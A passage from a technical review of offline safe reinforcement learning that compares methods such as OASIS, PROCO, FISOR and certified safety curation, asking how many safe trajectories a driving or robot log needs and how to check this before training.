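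The claim that OASIS is data-efficient is based on a test with the tempting BallCircle dataset. Yao and colleagues still obtained a good policy when the generated data was less than 2 percent of the size of the log. The complete log has 886 trajectories of 200 steps, so 2 percent is at most about 3,500 transitions, or 114 generated sequences. The other methods did much worse with little data. But the experiment reduced only the generated data, not the log that the generator learned from. It shows that BCQ-Lag needs few transitions if they are good, but it does not test how OASIS would perform with fewer safe trajectories in the log.

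OASIS takes longer to train than a method that uses the log directly. The generator took about four hours and BCQ-Lag another hour and a half on a server with two professional graphics cards. Yao and colleagues say that achieving zero violations remains difficult when the logged behaviour is imperfect. Reward barely changed between 10, 20 and 40 denoising steps, but the normalised cost on BallCircle was 0.72, 0.45 and 0.99 respectively, which leaves almost no margin below the cost limit at 40 steps.

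### Generation and augmentation since 2025

Several recent methods generate data for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, which has no cost budget. Their experiments therefore don't test datasets with few safe trajectories, but they identify weaknesses that would also matter when generating safe data. *FaST* (2026) warns that a faithful generator reproduces the policy that produced its training data, even if that policy is mediocre, as the CVAE did. FaST generates ten candidates and keeps the best. Training on the selected data beat training on real data in 11 of 12 settings with medium-quality logs.

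Another approach is to generate a large pool of transitions and filter it, instead of selecting among ten candidates. In the same study, filtering beat the best-of-ten approach on one simulated robot, tied on another and lost on a third. It also required generating five times as much data and discarded some of the states the pool covered. A safety filter could likewise remove dense traffic from a generated driving dataset if most of the generated drives through it were unsafe.

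*BiTrajDiff* (2025) generates a possible past and a possible future for the same state and joins them there, which can link behaviours that were separate in the log. A generator that works in only one direction, forwards or backwards, tends to preserve the connections between trajectories that the log already had. OASIS generates forwards from a logged state, so it may have this limitation, although Yao and colleagues describe their generator as stitching trajectories.

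Some stitching methods join states that are close in straight-line distance, but two cars on either side of a motorway barrier are metres apart and could be minutes from each other by road. *ASTRO* (2025) instead estimates how long it takes to get from one state to another. It also points out that a poor inverse dynamics model recovers actions that don't lead to the planned states, a risk that OASIS shares. To correct this, ASTRO simulates the actions and uses the deviation from the plan to adjust them.

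Augmentation can also change only the labels. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds the closest safe trajectory on the Pareto frontier, the trajectories that no other beats on both reward and cost, and uses it to add relabelled data. This gives a sequence model more examples of how to respond to an ambitious request. But it adds no new states or actions, so the company would get more copies of the 12 drives that are both safe and quick.

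A diffusion model that only imitates an unsafe log can make a policy more faithful to that log. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model as a regulariser to keep the policy near the behaviour policy. Its upper bound on the policy's cost is the behaviour policy's cost plus a term that grows with the distance between the two policies. The company's log has an assumed average cost of 48 against a budget of 20, so the bound gives no assurance of safety even if that distance is zero.

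### Collecting more safe data

If the company recorded another 1,000 drives by the same mixture of drivers, the number of safe and quick drives would rise from 12 to about 24, and the estimation error for such driving would fall by a factor of 1.4. If it instead asked a driver who is both safe and quick to record 100 drives in the same conditions, the number would rise to 112 and the error would fall by a factor of about 3.1. The share of all drives that are safe would rise only from 24 to 31 percent.

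*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) studies how the quantity and quality of initial data affect later learning. The agent learns from recorded demonstrations and then continues to learn in the environment. Some demonstrations reach a goal, and others deliberately break the safety constraint so that the agent learns what is unsafe. From the demonstrations, the agent estimates a safe set, the states from which it expects to succeed. It acts only on plans that are likely enough to end in the safe set and have at most a 20 percent estimated chance of violating the constraint.

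One study varied the number of demonstrations in three navigation tasks with camera-like images. In SimplePointBot, where the agent steers around a block by choosing its velocity, it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. In Bottleneck, where the agent must pass through a narrow pipe, it earned none with fewer than 50. In SimpleVelocityBot, where the agent controls acceleration and can't observe its own speed, none of the tested numbers of demonstrations produced a reliable policy.

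With too few demonstrations, the agents failed by becoming too cautious. They often missed the goal, so they lowered their estimates of success and their safe sets shrank. They then explored less and eventually stayed at the start. In one SimplePointBot run, the safe set was effectively empty after 50 updates.

Quessy and colleagues reduced the problem with "optimistic forgetting", which deletes the most recent 25 episodes from the training data if the agent's return has been too low. SimplePointBot then needed only 25 demonstrations, and SimpleVelocityBot succeeded with 125. However, deleting failures may also delete evidence that a place is dangerous, and the learning curves show return, not how often the agent hit something. The thresholds apply to one algorithm on three simple tasks, so they don't indicate how many drives the company would need.

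To study data quality, they compared three sources of data on SimplePointBot, each with 100 demonstrations that reached the goal and 100 that broke the constraint. The first set came from hand-written controllers. The second used those controllers for the violations and a trained policy for reaching the goal. The third came entirely from unsupervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent practises a variety of skills without being given the task's reward.

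The agent learned fastest from the controllers' demonstrations. The learned policies reached the goal but had trouble stopping there, which made the goal's value less clear in the data. But after 50 more episodes of practice, the agent that started from the unsupervised data had a larger safe set and a more detailed estimate of which states were valuable. Quessy and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of its demonstrations.

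Unsupervised collection removes the need for expert drivers, but it isn't safe on a road, so a company could do it only in a simulator. The policy that produced the demonstrations trained for 4 million steps, and the violating demonstrations came from starting it at random positions and keeping the episodes in which it broke the constraint.

A robot can collect data more cautiously by staying near a demonstration that already works. *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* (2025) describes SART, a method in which a robot varies a human demonstration by itself to learn from nearby positions. SART allows less variation where the task needs precision, such as near contact with an object, whereas an earlier method, MILES, allows the same amount everywhere. A car could similarly vary its lane position on an empty road but not beside a lorry. The extra data around a known safe trajectory might address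 the drift that can make a policy unsafe when it has learned from only a few episodes, but this method can't supply a safe merge into heavy traffic if nobody has demonstrated one.

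## Is a larger share of safe data always better?

A log with almost no violations can be as hard to learn from as a log full of them, because many methods learn what to avoid from recorded violations. Careful data collection produces such logs. Test drivers brake before they hit anything, and robot operators stop the arm before it strikes the table. Cloning complete safe trajectories needs no violations, but methods that estimate cost or feasibility rely on them alone to tell safe actions from unsafe ones.

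### A cost critic without costs

If every logged cost is zero, a cost critic that predicts $Q_c(s,a)=0$ for every state and action fits the log perfectly. The estimated cost is then below any positive budget, so a Lagrangian method lowers its multiplier to zero and becomes an ordinary offline learner that maximises reward.

FISOR, which classifies states by whether the log shows a way to avoid all future violations, fails in a similar way. If no logged state is in violation, so that $h(s)=-1$ throughout, a constant feasibility value of $-1$ fits the log perfectly. Every state then looks feasible and every action passes the safety test, so the policy imitates the most rewarding logged actions. Choosing the safest of several candidate actions doesn't help, because their predicted feasibility values differ only by the network's random errors.

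In a log with no recorded violations, some states look safe but would lead to a crash. Suppose a test driver approaches a queue too fast and a supervisor takes over one second before the collision. The log shows a fast approach with no cost, although the car would have crashed without the supervisor. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls these states safe but infeasible. Standard formulations leave this problem out. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), for instance, defines its dataset as containing both safe and unsafe trajectories.

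### Removing the violations from a benchmark

Xue and colleagues deleted the unsafe samples from the DSRL logs of 17 SafetyGymnasium tasks, 12 in navigation and five with speed limits. The remaining logs contain no violations, but many of their samples led up to one, so the logs are not made up only of safe trajectories as defined here.

FISOR exceeded the budget on all 17 tasks, with an average normalised cost of 10.70. Zheng and colleagues tested it on nine of these tasks in their FISOR paper, using the complete logs and the same budget of 10. The table gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost, on those nine.

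| Method | Complete logs | Logs without unsafe samples |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.35 / 6.05 | 0.34 / 4.42 |
| COptiDICE | 0.29 / 5.94 | 0.32 / 2.92 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.38 / 11.38 | 0.39 / 11.53 |
| CDT | 0.50 / 4.31 | 0.57 / 8.06 |
| CPQ | 0.02 / 10.58 | 0.35 / 24.90 |
| FISOR | 0.30 / 0.35 | 0.60 / 12.63 |

When the training data contained no violations, FISOR earned twice the reward at 36 times the cost. CPQ's reward also rose sharply, because its cost test no longer rejected any logged action. CDT's cost nearly doubled, probably because every remaining-cost label in the log was zero. With identical labels, the model cannot learn how its actions should depend on the requested cost, so only the requested reward guides them.

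Behavior cloning and COptiDICE, which imitate logged actions and learn little from the violations, became safer. The two columns come from separate papers, and Xue and colleagues trained the budgeted methods with a cost limit of zero, so small differences mean little, though the stricter limit can't explain why costs rose.

Cloning still exceeded the budget on all 17 tasks, even though BC-Safe, which clones only complete safe trajectories, met it on most DSRL tasks. The difference probably comes from the steps leading up to each violation. A clone of Xue and colleagues' logs learns to drive fast towards the queue and has no supervisor to take over. A policy can therefore learn unsafe behaviour from a log that contains only safe steps.

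### Supplying the missing violations with PROCO

Xue and colleagues' remedy, PROCO, simulates the violations missing from the log. It first trains seven neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action and keeps the five most accurate on held-out data.

A large language model then writes a cost function as a short program. PROCO gives it a plain-language description of the observations and the safety rule, and specifies that the function must also flag states close to a violation. PROCO then checks that each version flags all of a set of 100 real unsafe samples and 10 to 30 percent of the safe log. If a version fails, the language model receives the result and tries again, up to ten times.

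In one navigation task, the rule was to stay more than 0.3 metres from hazards and avoid touching pillars. The first program flagged only 2 percent of the safe samples. The second widened the hazard distance to 0.6 metres and flagged 40 percent, and the third used 0.45 metres. Walker2d, a two-legged robot, has a speed limit, but its recorded speed is the speed at the end of a step, which can be lower than the speed during it. A program with a 5 percent margin therefore missed two of the 100 unsafe samples, and Xue and colleagues ended with a margin of 15 percent.

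PROCO next starts from logged states and simulates what the current policy would do, with some random noise in its actions. It keeps only the simulated sequences that contain a violation, and also relabels the original log with the new cost function. For simulated steps, the feasibility value assumes the worst prediction among the networks $\hat T$:

$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V_h(s')\Big\}.$$

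The policy trains only on the logged actions, so simulation errors can affect its estimate of danger but not the behaviour it imitates.

Xue and colleagues prove that this procedure identifies infeasible states if the true next state is always among the networks' predictions and every infeasible state leads to a violation within $H$ steps. With $h$ equal to $-1$ for safe states and $1$ for unsafe ones, the estimated value of an infeasible state is at least $2\gamma^{H}-1$. At a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is positive for $H$ up to 68, so the state is correctly identified as infeasible.

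Real models make errors that accumulate over a simulated sequence, so a second theorem subtracts a penalty that grows with the model error and the number of steps to the violation. For this reason, the cautious cost function moves the labelled danger closer to the infeasible states, so that shorter simulations can reach it. In practice, PROCO simulates a single step.

With PROCO, FISOR met the budget on 15 of the 17 tasks, and its average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60. On the nine tasks in the table, its cost was 0.36, close to the 0.35 of ordinary FISOR trained on all the real violations, but its reward was about 0.15 instead of 0.30. On several tasks, such as CarButton2 and CarPush2, the policy was safe but earned almost no reward.

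Removing parts of PROCO shows that much of its reduction in cost comes from the cost function. Relabelling the log without any simulation gave an average cost of 1.27, far below FISOR's 10.70, and simulating without relabelling gave 1.01. Simulating five steps instead of one raised the average cost to 4.41. Nearly all of that increase came from the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to predict. Xue and colleagues note that a human expert could write the cost function instead of a language model. Either way, the function must depend on quantities the agent observes, and PROCO doesn't yet work with camera images.

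Xue and colleagues also prove that adding PROCO to an existing method can't make it underestimate danger more than before. The proof doesn't cover behaviour, which sometimes got worse. On the Walker2d task, adding PROCO raised normalised cost from 0.39 to 2.83 for CAPS and from 0 to 2.08 for the method by Koirala and colleagues.

### Putting the violations back

To find out how many violations FISOR needs, Xue and colleagues restored 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent of the unsafe data on all 17 tasks. As they restored more, PROCO's reward stayed about the same and its cost rose moderately. They attribute the rise to the cloning part of PROCO, which now had unsafe actions to imitate. PROCO was much safer than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. At 100 percent, PROCO had lower cost, but FISOR alone had higher reward.

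The test at 10 percent was repeated with three random selections of unsafe data. FISOR's average cost ranged from 6.75 to 7.05, and PROCO's from 0.73 to 0.76. FISOR's average reward was at least 0.43, about three times PROCO's. PROCO met the budget on 11 of the 17 tasks with each selection, compared with 15 when it trained without the unsafe data. Adding a few real violations therefore made it slightly less safe.

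The effect differs between tasks, which the averages don't show. Including a tenth of the violations cut FISOR's cost from 16.13 to almost zero on HalfCheetahVelocity and from 10.47 to between 0.94 and 1.62 on AntVelocity, but cost stayed above 10 on PointButton2. In the velocity tasks, the speed limit depends on one or two numbers in the observation, so a few violations are enough to locate it. In PointButton2, hazards can appear anywhere around the robot, so a small sample of collisions covers few of the possible arrangements.

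An earlier method, DEA-RRL, shows why the variety of failures matters as well as their number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, where dead ends are infeasible states. The method uses a fixed log to train a safety critic and a recovery policy that minimises danger. An ordinary policy then learns the task by acting in the environment, and the recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's risk estimate for an action is too high.

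They state that the log must cover a wide range of unsafe trajectories. Half of its 2 million transitions came from training an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, whose failures tended to resemble each other. They therefore collected the other half by taking random actions, and kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. This is nearly the opposite of BC-Safe's filter, which keeps only safe trajectories. The study supports the need for variety, but it didn't test how the critic would perform with fewer failures.

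The critic and recovery policy also worked with a policy trained entirely offline. On PointGoal1, where any violation ended the episode, an offline policy trained without regard to safety had a violation rate of 76 percent. When the recovery policy controlled about a third of the steps, the rate fell to 4 percent and reward fell from 12.7 to 9.9. A company could not collect random driving data on a public road, so this approach would need a simulator or a test track.

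### The survival instinct

Even methods that learn values do not always need violations in their data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 policies and found that some offline methods perform well with the wrong reward. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On several datasets for a hopping robot, policies trained on these labels outperformed the policy that produced the data, and they kept the robot upright for longer than it did.

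Their explanation is that a pessimistic method assigns low value to whatever the log doesn't contain, so it learns to stay where it has data. They call this the survival instinct. A sufficiently pessimistic method behaves as if it were solving a constrained problem in which the cost is 1 for any state-action pair outside the log and 0 for any pair inside it. If the log covers only safe states, a policy that stays inside it is also safe.

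The effect reaches several steps ahead. Suppose that a method values anything outside the log at $-1$ per step for ever, and that careful driving earns 0 per step. A reckless stretch that earns 1 per step for $k$ steps and then leaves the log is worth

$$\frac{1-2\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma},$$

which is negative for up to 68 steps at a discount factor of 0.99. The method therefore rejects the fast approach to the queue if the recording stops within 68 steps, with no cost label at all. If the recording stops later, the reward outweighs the distant penalty, and the method needs stronger pessimism.

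Behavior cloning does not account for later consequences in this way. In a small grid with lava, Li and colleagues ended each logged trajectory when it touched the lava. A pessimistic method reached the goal with all three kinds of wrong reward, but a cloned policy failed because it copied common moves in the log that led to the lava. They note that cloning needs a stronger condition, such as complete trajectories without interventions or time limits. This fits the failure of cloning in Xue and colleagues' tests.

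The safety result holds when the method is pessimistic enough, the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the log. For the policy to earn a high reward as well, either the reward labels must be correct or the data must be biased towards good behaviour. In the hopping data, that bias came from episode length, because a robot that fell ended its episode early and earned less. The effect mostly disappeared on data from many different policies, where only some of the many ways to stay within the log are good. It also disappeared for a running robot whose episodes were all equally long.

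Li and colleagues removed every transition that incurred a safety cost from SafetyGymnasium logs and trained two pessimistic methods, ATAC and PSPI, on what remained. Without a cost critic or a cost budget, both performed about as well as the best specialised method on each task, which was trained on the full log. Costs were low except on the circle tasks. Li and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

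This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' results. They also deleted the unsafe samples from SafetyGymnasium logs, but found most methods unsafe. The most likely explanation is that the methods use different types of pessimism. FISOR learns values only from logged actions, so its training doesn't lower the estimate for a state where the recording stops, while ATAC and PSPI penalise unknown futures. In Li and colleagues' tests, a method that learned the same way as FISOR often kept the robots upright no longer than the policy that had produced the data. Xue and colleagues didn't test ATAC or PSPI, so a direct comparison is needed to test this explanation.

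### The shape of the curve for each family

Some methods are safest at an intermediate share of safe data. The table shows how safety is likely to vary with that share if the number of safe trajectories stays fixed and the number of unsafe ones changes.

| Family | Safety as the safe share rises towards 100% |
|---|---|
| Cloning the whole log | Improves throughout, provided the safe trajectories are complete |
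| Filtering before training (BC-Safe, B2R) | Flat, since the training data don't change |
| Cost critics (BCQ-Lag, CPQ) | May improve at first, then worsens as violations run out |
| Requested cost (CDT) | Improves at first, then worsens as all cost labels approach zero |
| Feasibility estimates (FISOR) | Good over a wide middle range, then fails abruptly while reward rises |
| Pessimistic learning without costs (ATAC, PSPI) | Poor until almost all unsafe data are gone, then good |

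The curve for cost critics is the least certain, because BCQ-Lag was unsafe on both kinds of log and so has no middle range where it is safe. TraC, which learns from contrasting sets of trajectories, should also decline at the highest shares of safe data, since policies trained only on its desirable set did worse than those trained on both sets.

The results with restored violations give a rough idea of where FISOR's decline begins. If the company kept its 240 safe drives and 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of its 760 unsafe ones, safe drives would make up 76, 61, 39 or 24 percent of its data. On the benchmark, FISOR was unsafe on most tasks with 10 percent of the unsafe trajectories and safe with the complete logs.

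The critic needs enough violations of enough kinds, whatever fraction of the log they make up, so the safe share alone wouldn't show whether a log can train it well. A fleet with a million recorded drives, 99 percent of them safe, gives the critic 10,000 unsafe drives to learn from. The company's log, with its 240 safe drives, would have the same safe share if it held only two or three unsafe ones.

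## Can one tell before training whether a dataset holds enough safe behaviour?

Before training, the company can count the safe drives in its log, plot their costs against their rewards, or ask experts to review a sample. A stricter check, from Haroon and Fleming, tests whether a learned safety score can pick out a training set that is mostly safe. Other checks use the log to estimate the risk of a particular policy or action.

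### Plots and samples

If the log records the cost of every drive, one can compute the safe count and safe share directly. The cost-reward plot also helps identify tempting datasets, which have few or no points with low cost and high reward. But the plot doesn't show whether imitating the safe trajectories will produce a safe policy. In the navigation tasks PointCircle1 and PointCircle2, cost and reward rise together about equally strongly (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.84), so their plots should look similar. Haroon and Fleming cloned the safe trajectories from each and got average costs of 4.7 and 44.2, against a budget of 25.

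If the company doesn't have a cost for every drive, it can estimate the safe share from a random sample. If experts review 200 drives and find 48 within budget, the estimated share is 24 percent, and the one-sided 90 percent Clopper-Pearson lower bound, an exact limit for a proportion, is about 20 percent. If they review only 50 drives and find 12 within budget, the bound falls to about 16 percent. Reviewing 200 drives takes less expert time than reviewing all of them, but it doesn't identify the safe drives among the other 800.

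### Certified safety curation

Haroon and Fleming's method, certified safety curation, finds likely safe trajectories and then tests the result. It starts with 1,000 pairs of short clips, each 30 steps long, and a judgment of which clip in each pair is safer. From these, neural networks learn a value $V(s)$ for each state, with the probability that clip $A$ is safer than clip $B$ given by

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_{s\in A}V(s)-\sum_{s\in B}V(s)\Big),$$

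where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The comparisons constrain only sums over clips, so the value of any single state is unreliable. Each trajectory's score is the average value of its states, and the errors in single states largely cancel in this average.

Next, someone labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories as over or under budget. The method doesn't train the score on these labels, so they can test it independently. The method first selects the 15 percent of trajectories with the highest scores and tests whether the labels are strong enough evidence that at most 25 percent of them are unsafe. It repeats the test on the top 20 percent, and so on up to the top 70 percent, stopping at the first failure and returning the largest selection that passed. If the first test fails, the method instead keeps a top-scoring share equal to the Clopper-Pearson bound on the safe share and reports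 this selection as uncertified.

In the company's log, the first test checks whether at most 25 percent of the 150 highest-scoring drives are unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled drives should be among them. Suppose 38 of the 150 are unsafe, just over the limit. By the hypergeometric distribution, a random sample of 30 would then contain four or fewer unsafe drives 6.8 percent of the time, and five or fewer 16 percent of the time. Haroon and Fleming allow a 10 percent chance of error, so the selection passes if at most four of the 30 labelled drives (13 percent) are unsafe, a much lower share than the 25 percent limit.

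If the labels are a random sample, the procedure has at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a selection with more than 25 percent unsafe trajectories. This bound holds even if the score is poor, because a poor score only makes certificates rarer. It requires correct budget labels, which in these experiments came from the simulator rather than from people.

The guarantee is that at most 10 percent of label samples lead to a wrong certificate, so more than 10 percent of the certificates issued can be wrong. Haroon and Fleming simulated 2,000 label samples for each of three trained scores. On the navigation task PointGoal2, where even the cleanest selection exceeds the limit, about 5 percent of the samples led to a certificate, and every certificate was wrong. On PointGoal1, 65 percent did, and 7 percent of those certificates were wrong. The share of certificates that are wrong is at most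 10 percent divided by the certification rate. This bound is about 15 percent for PointGoal1, but it is above 100 percent for PointGoal2 and therefore useless there.

The company can estimate its certification rate from the same 200 labels, but on tasks where certificates are rare, the estimate was 3 to 13 times too high. The company also can't safely keep drawing new samples until one passes. The error limit applies to each attempt, so on a log with no clean selection, five independent attempts could have up to a 41 percent chance of producing a wrong certificate.

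### The purity margin

The purity margin is the permitted unsafe share, here 25 percent, minus the unsafe share of the cleanest selection the thresholds can produce. The cleanest selection is usually the first, which is also the most selective. The procedure stops if the first selection fails, so that selection also determines whether there is a certificate at all. The table shows the chance of a certificate for the company's top 150 drives, assuming exactly 30 of the 200 labelled drives are among them.

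| Unsafe drives in the top 150 | Purity margin | Chance with 200 labels | Chance if every drive has a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (12%) | 13 points | 72% | 100% |
| 30 (20%) | 5 points | 23% | 100% |
| 38 (25.3%) | −0.3 points | 7% | 0% |
| 45 (30%) | −5 points | 2% | 0% |

If the margin is positive, the selection is clean enough, and buying more labels eventually leads to a certificate. A certificate would be wrong if the margin were negative, so its probability then stays below 10 percent however many labels the company buys. The probability of certification therefore rises as the margin goes above zero, sharply if there are many labels and gradually if there are few.

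Haroon and Fleming checked this on 198 artificial datasets, which they built from the logs of nine tasks by deleting safe trajectories to make a log less safe or unsafe ones to make it safer. They reran the tests with 200 labels and the original scores. The margins ranged from −35 to +25 points. When the margin was zero or negative, the certification rate never exceeded 8 percent. When it was positive, the rate rose along an S-shaped curve and reached 100 percent at a margin of about 20 points.

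The experiment varies the share of safe trajectories over a wide range on many tasks, as a test of degradation should, but Haroon and Fleming did not retrain any policy on the altered logs. It therefore shows how the chance of a certificate changes as safe trajectories become scarcer, not how a policy's reward or cost changes.

The share of safe trajectories in a log can alone rule out a certificate. The first selection contains 15 percent of the log, and at least three quarters of that selection must be safe. The log therefore needs a safe share of at least $0.15\times0.75$, or about 11.3 percent, even if the score ranks every safe trajectory first. BallRun and BallCircle have only 9.0 and 9.7 percent. CarCircle has 11.4 percent, so it would need an almost perfect ranking. None of the three received a certificate in any of five runs, yet the policies cloned from the uncertified selections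 met the budget on all three tasks.

A smaller first selection would avoid this limit but contain fewer labelled trajectories. The top 5 percent of the log would contain only about ten of the 200. Haroon and Fleming also found that the very highest scores were unreliable.

### The price of a certificate

On PointGoal1, where the margin is 12.7 points, Haroon and Fleming's exact formula gives a 66 percent chance of a certificate with 200 labels. About one company in three with such a log would therefore get no certificate, even though a clean selection exists. A 90 percent chance requires at least 360 labels, because only about 15 percent of labels bear on the first test, roughly 30 out of 200 or 54 out of 360.

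The number of labels needed for a certificate rises steeply as the margin shrinks. The table gives the number at which half of the simulated samples led to a certificate.

| Task | Purity margin (points) | Labels for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| CarRun | 20.9 | 64 |
| PointGoal1 | 12.7 | 140 |
| Walker2d | 11.0 | 203 |
| CarGoal1 | 7.9 | 318 |
| HalfCheetah | 6.1 | 501 |
| DroneRun | 4.6 | 728 |
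| CarGoal2 | 3.7 | 1,064 |

Halving the margin roughly triples the number of labels needed. On DroneRun, 728 labels would cover more than a third of the 1,990 trajectories, so the company might do better to label the whole log and select the safe trajectories.

The labels could train a filter instead of testing one. Haroon and Fleming trained a classifier on the 200 labels alone, and a policy cloned from the data it selected met the budget on 11 of 15 tasks, compared with 12 for the full procedure. The clip comparisons therefore add little safety, and their main benefit is leaving all 200 labels free for the test.

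### Clean data and unsafe policies

With a limit of 25 percent, four of the 15 main tasks received certificates. The cloned policies met the budget on all four, and on eight of the other eleven. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that training will fail, partly because the label treats a trajectory slightly over budget as fully unsafe.

Selecting only safe trajectories does not guarantee a safe policy either. Policies cloned from only the truly safe trajectories exceeded the budget on PointButton2 and PointCircle2. Other methods did learn safe policies from the PointCircle2 dataset, but PointButton2 may lack a usable safe subset. On PointButton2, classifiers trained on 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels led to costs of 30.9, 24.5, 27.2 and 27.6, so only the 100-label classifier met the budget of 25, and only narrowly.

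On Swimmer, a speed-limit task with a cost budget of 20, 14.5 percent of the selected data were unsafe, well inside the 25 percent limit, but the cloned policy had an average cost of 58.9. This doesn't contradict a certificate, because the selection was the uncertified fallback. The average is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of about ±62 over five runs. A larger selection, based on the estimated safe share instead of its lower bound, gave a cost of 14.6, and Haroon and Fleming conclude that the smaller selection had removed data the policy needed. On Hopper, using the lower bound reduced the cost from 33 to 3, because the larger selection contained too many unsafe trajectories.

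Whether a dataset holds enough safe behaviour therefore depends on the learner and the budget. Its safe trajectories must be numerous and varied enough for that learner, and must make up a large enough share of its training data. Haroon and Fleming compared 235 selections with the policies cloned from them. After they removed differences between tasks, the unsafe share of a selection explained 41 percent of the variation in the policy's cost. Much of the rest may be hard to predict from the data. On PointCircle1, two of five runs of the same procedure gave average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three gave between 4.7 and 7.3. Across all tasks, the size and purity of a selection each explained only about a tenth of such differences between runs.

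The permitted unsafe share also has to suit the learner. When up to 40 percent could be unsafe, eight of nine tasks received certificates. Haroon and Fleming trained three learners on three certified selections from each of the eight. Cloning met the budget on 22 of the 24 selections, compared with 17 for CPL, which learns from clip comparisons, and 14 for CDT, a sequence model that seeks high reward. A log could thus be adequate for cloning but not for CDT.

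None of these tests measures reward. If the company selected 140 slow, safe drives and none of the 12 that are both safe and quick, the selection would pass easily. It may even get a higher safety score, since higher scores went with lower rewards on 13 of the 15 main tasks. To detect the problem, the company could compare the best rewards in the selection with those in the rest of the log, although a high reward from an unsafe drive may not be achievable within the budget.

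### Estimating a policy's cost from the log

Off-policy evaluation uses logged data to estimate a policy's safety cost without running the policy. The company would first have to train a policy to evaluate, perhaps a behaviour clone that needs little compute, but it could still do the check before any car drives with it.

Fitted Q-evaluation, a common technique, trains a critic to predict the future cost of one fixed policy. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested it within CAPS, the policy-switching method. When CAPS used fitted Q-evaluation for both reward and cost, it often predicted that actions would exceed the cost limit, fell back on the action with the lowest estimated cost, and earned little reward. When it used the technique only for reward, it did about as well as the original version. The paper attributes this to estimation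 error, which does more harm in cost estimates than in reward estimates.

*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which logged data lead a critic to underestimate cost. It proposes training several cost critics and comparing an upper confidence bound, instead of a single estimate, with the budget. If the critics' estimates of a policy's cost average 18 but vary widely, the upper bound might be 24, and the method would treat the policy as unsafe at a budget of 20. This reduces the risk of an unsafe policy but also excludes some safe ones. Since estimates can be too high or too low, the company can't correct them by adding a fixed amount.

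Scarce safe data make cost estimates less precise, so an upper bound on cost may exceed the budget for every candidate policy. That would suggest insufficient data, but a poor critic could also cause it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls off-policy evaluation of cost constraints "highly unstable" and proposes a method that avoids it.

### Guarantees from transition counts

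If a problem has a limited number of states, the log can support a guarantee about the learned policy's actions, not just about its training data. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield, which removes risky actions before the policy can choose them. The method must be given the unsafe states, the goal states and the possible transitions between states, and it estimates the transition probabilities from the log.

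For each state $s$ and action $a$, the method counts how often each next state followed. It then surrounds each estimated probability with an interval of half-width

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N(s,a)}},$$

where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the pair appears in the log. The permitted error $\delta_T$ for one transition is the total permitted error, 10 percent in the experiments, divided by the number of possible transitions. Within these intervals, the method finds the worst case for each action and calculates the chance of reaching a goal without first entering an unsafe state. If the chance of failure is above a threshold, the shield blocks the action.

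Suppose an 8-by-8 grid has four actions per square and three possible next squares per action, or 768 transitions. If the log contains 100 attempts at an action beside a hole and none ended in the hole, the interval for the probability of falling still extends to 22 percent. A shield with a 20 percent threshold would block this action until the log held about 121 attempts without a fall. The FrozenLake log of 200 random trajectories described earlier averages at most about 39 steps per state-action pair, which gives a half-width of 35 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm learned the optimal path from that log, so proving that an action is safe can take far more data than learning a good policy.

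The shield counts transitions from every trajectory, including those that end badly, so the data it needs depends on how often each action appears in each state, not directly on the share of safe trajectories. A log with few safe trajectories could be enough if it covers the important actions well.

Galesloot and colleagues added shields to two methods that try to improve on the policy that produced the log, and tested them on four small problems, with 1,000 runs per setting. The shielded versions did better on small datasets, especially in the worst 1 percent of runs. In a maze with two moving ghosts and about 118,000 states, at every dataset size, the worst 1 percent of shielded runs did better on average than the unshielded runs as a whole. On Frozen Lake, an 8-by-8 grid with holes, the shielded methods learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but not to reach the goal, so their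 reward was barely above zero. The unshielded methods also missed the goal, and their policies included unsafe actions.

Galesloot and colleagues infer safety indirectly, from reward. Only unsafe states have negative reward, but a positive average could still include occasional failures. The guarantee is also narrower than a cost budget, because it limits the risk from each state onwards and ignores risks the policy has already taken. At a threshold of 20 percent, a policy that took a new 20 percent risk at each of five successive steps would fail about 67 percent of the time.

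The guarantee also assumes that every state has at least one action below the risk threshold. If the log is too sparse for that, the practical version allows the actions closest to the threshold, but the guarantee no longer holds. The company could use the states with no action below the threshold to find where its log is too thin, but it would first have to reduce its roads and traffic to a finite list of states. A finer list would leave fewer recorded attempts for each state.
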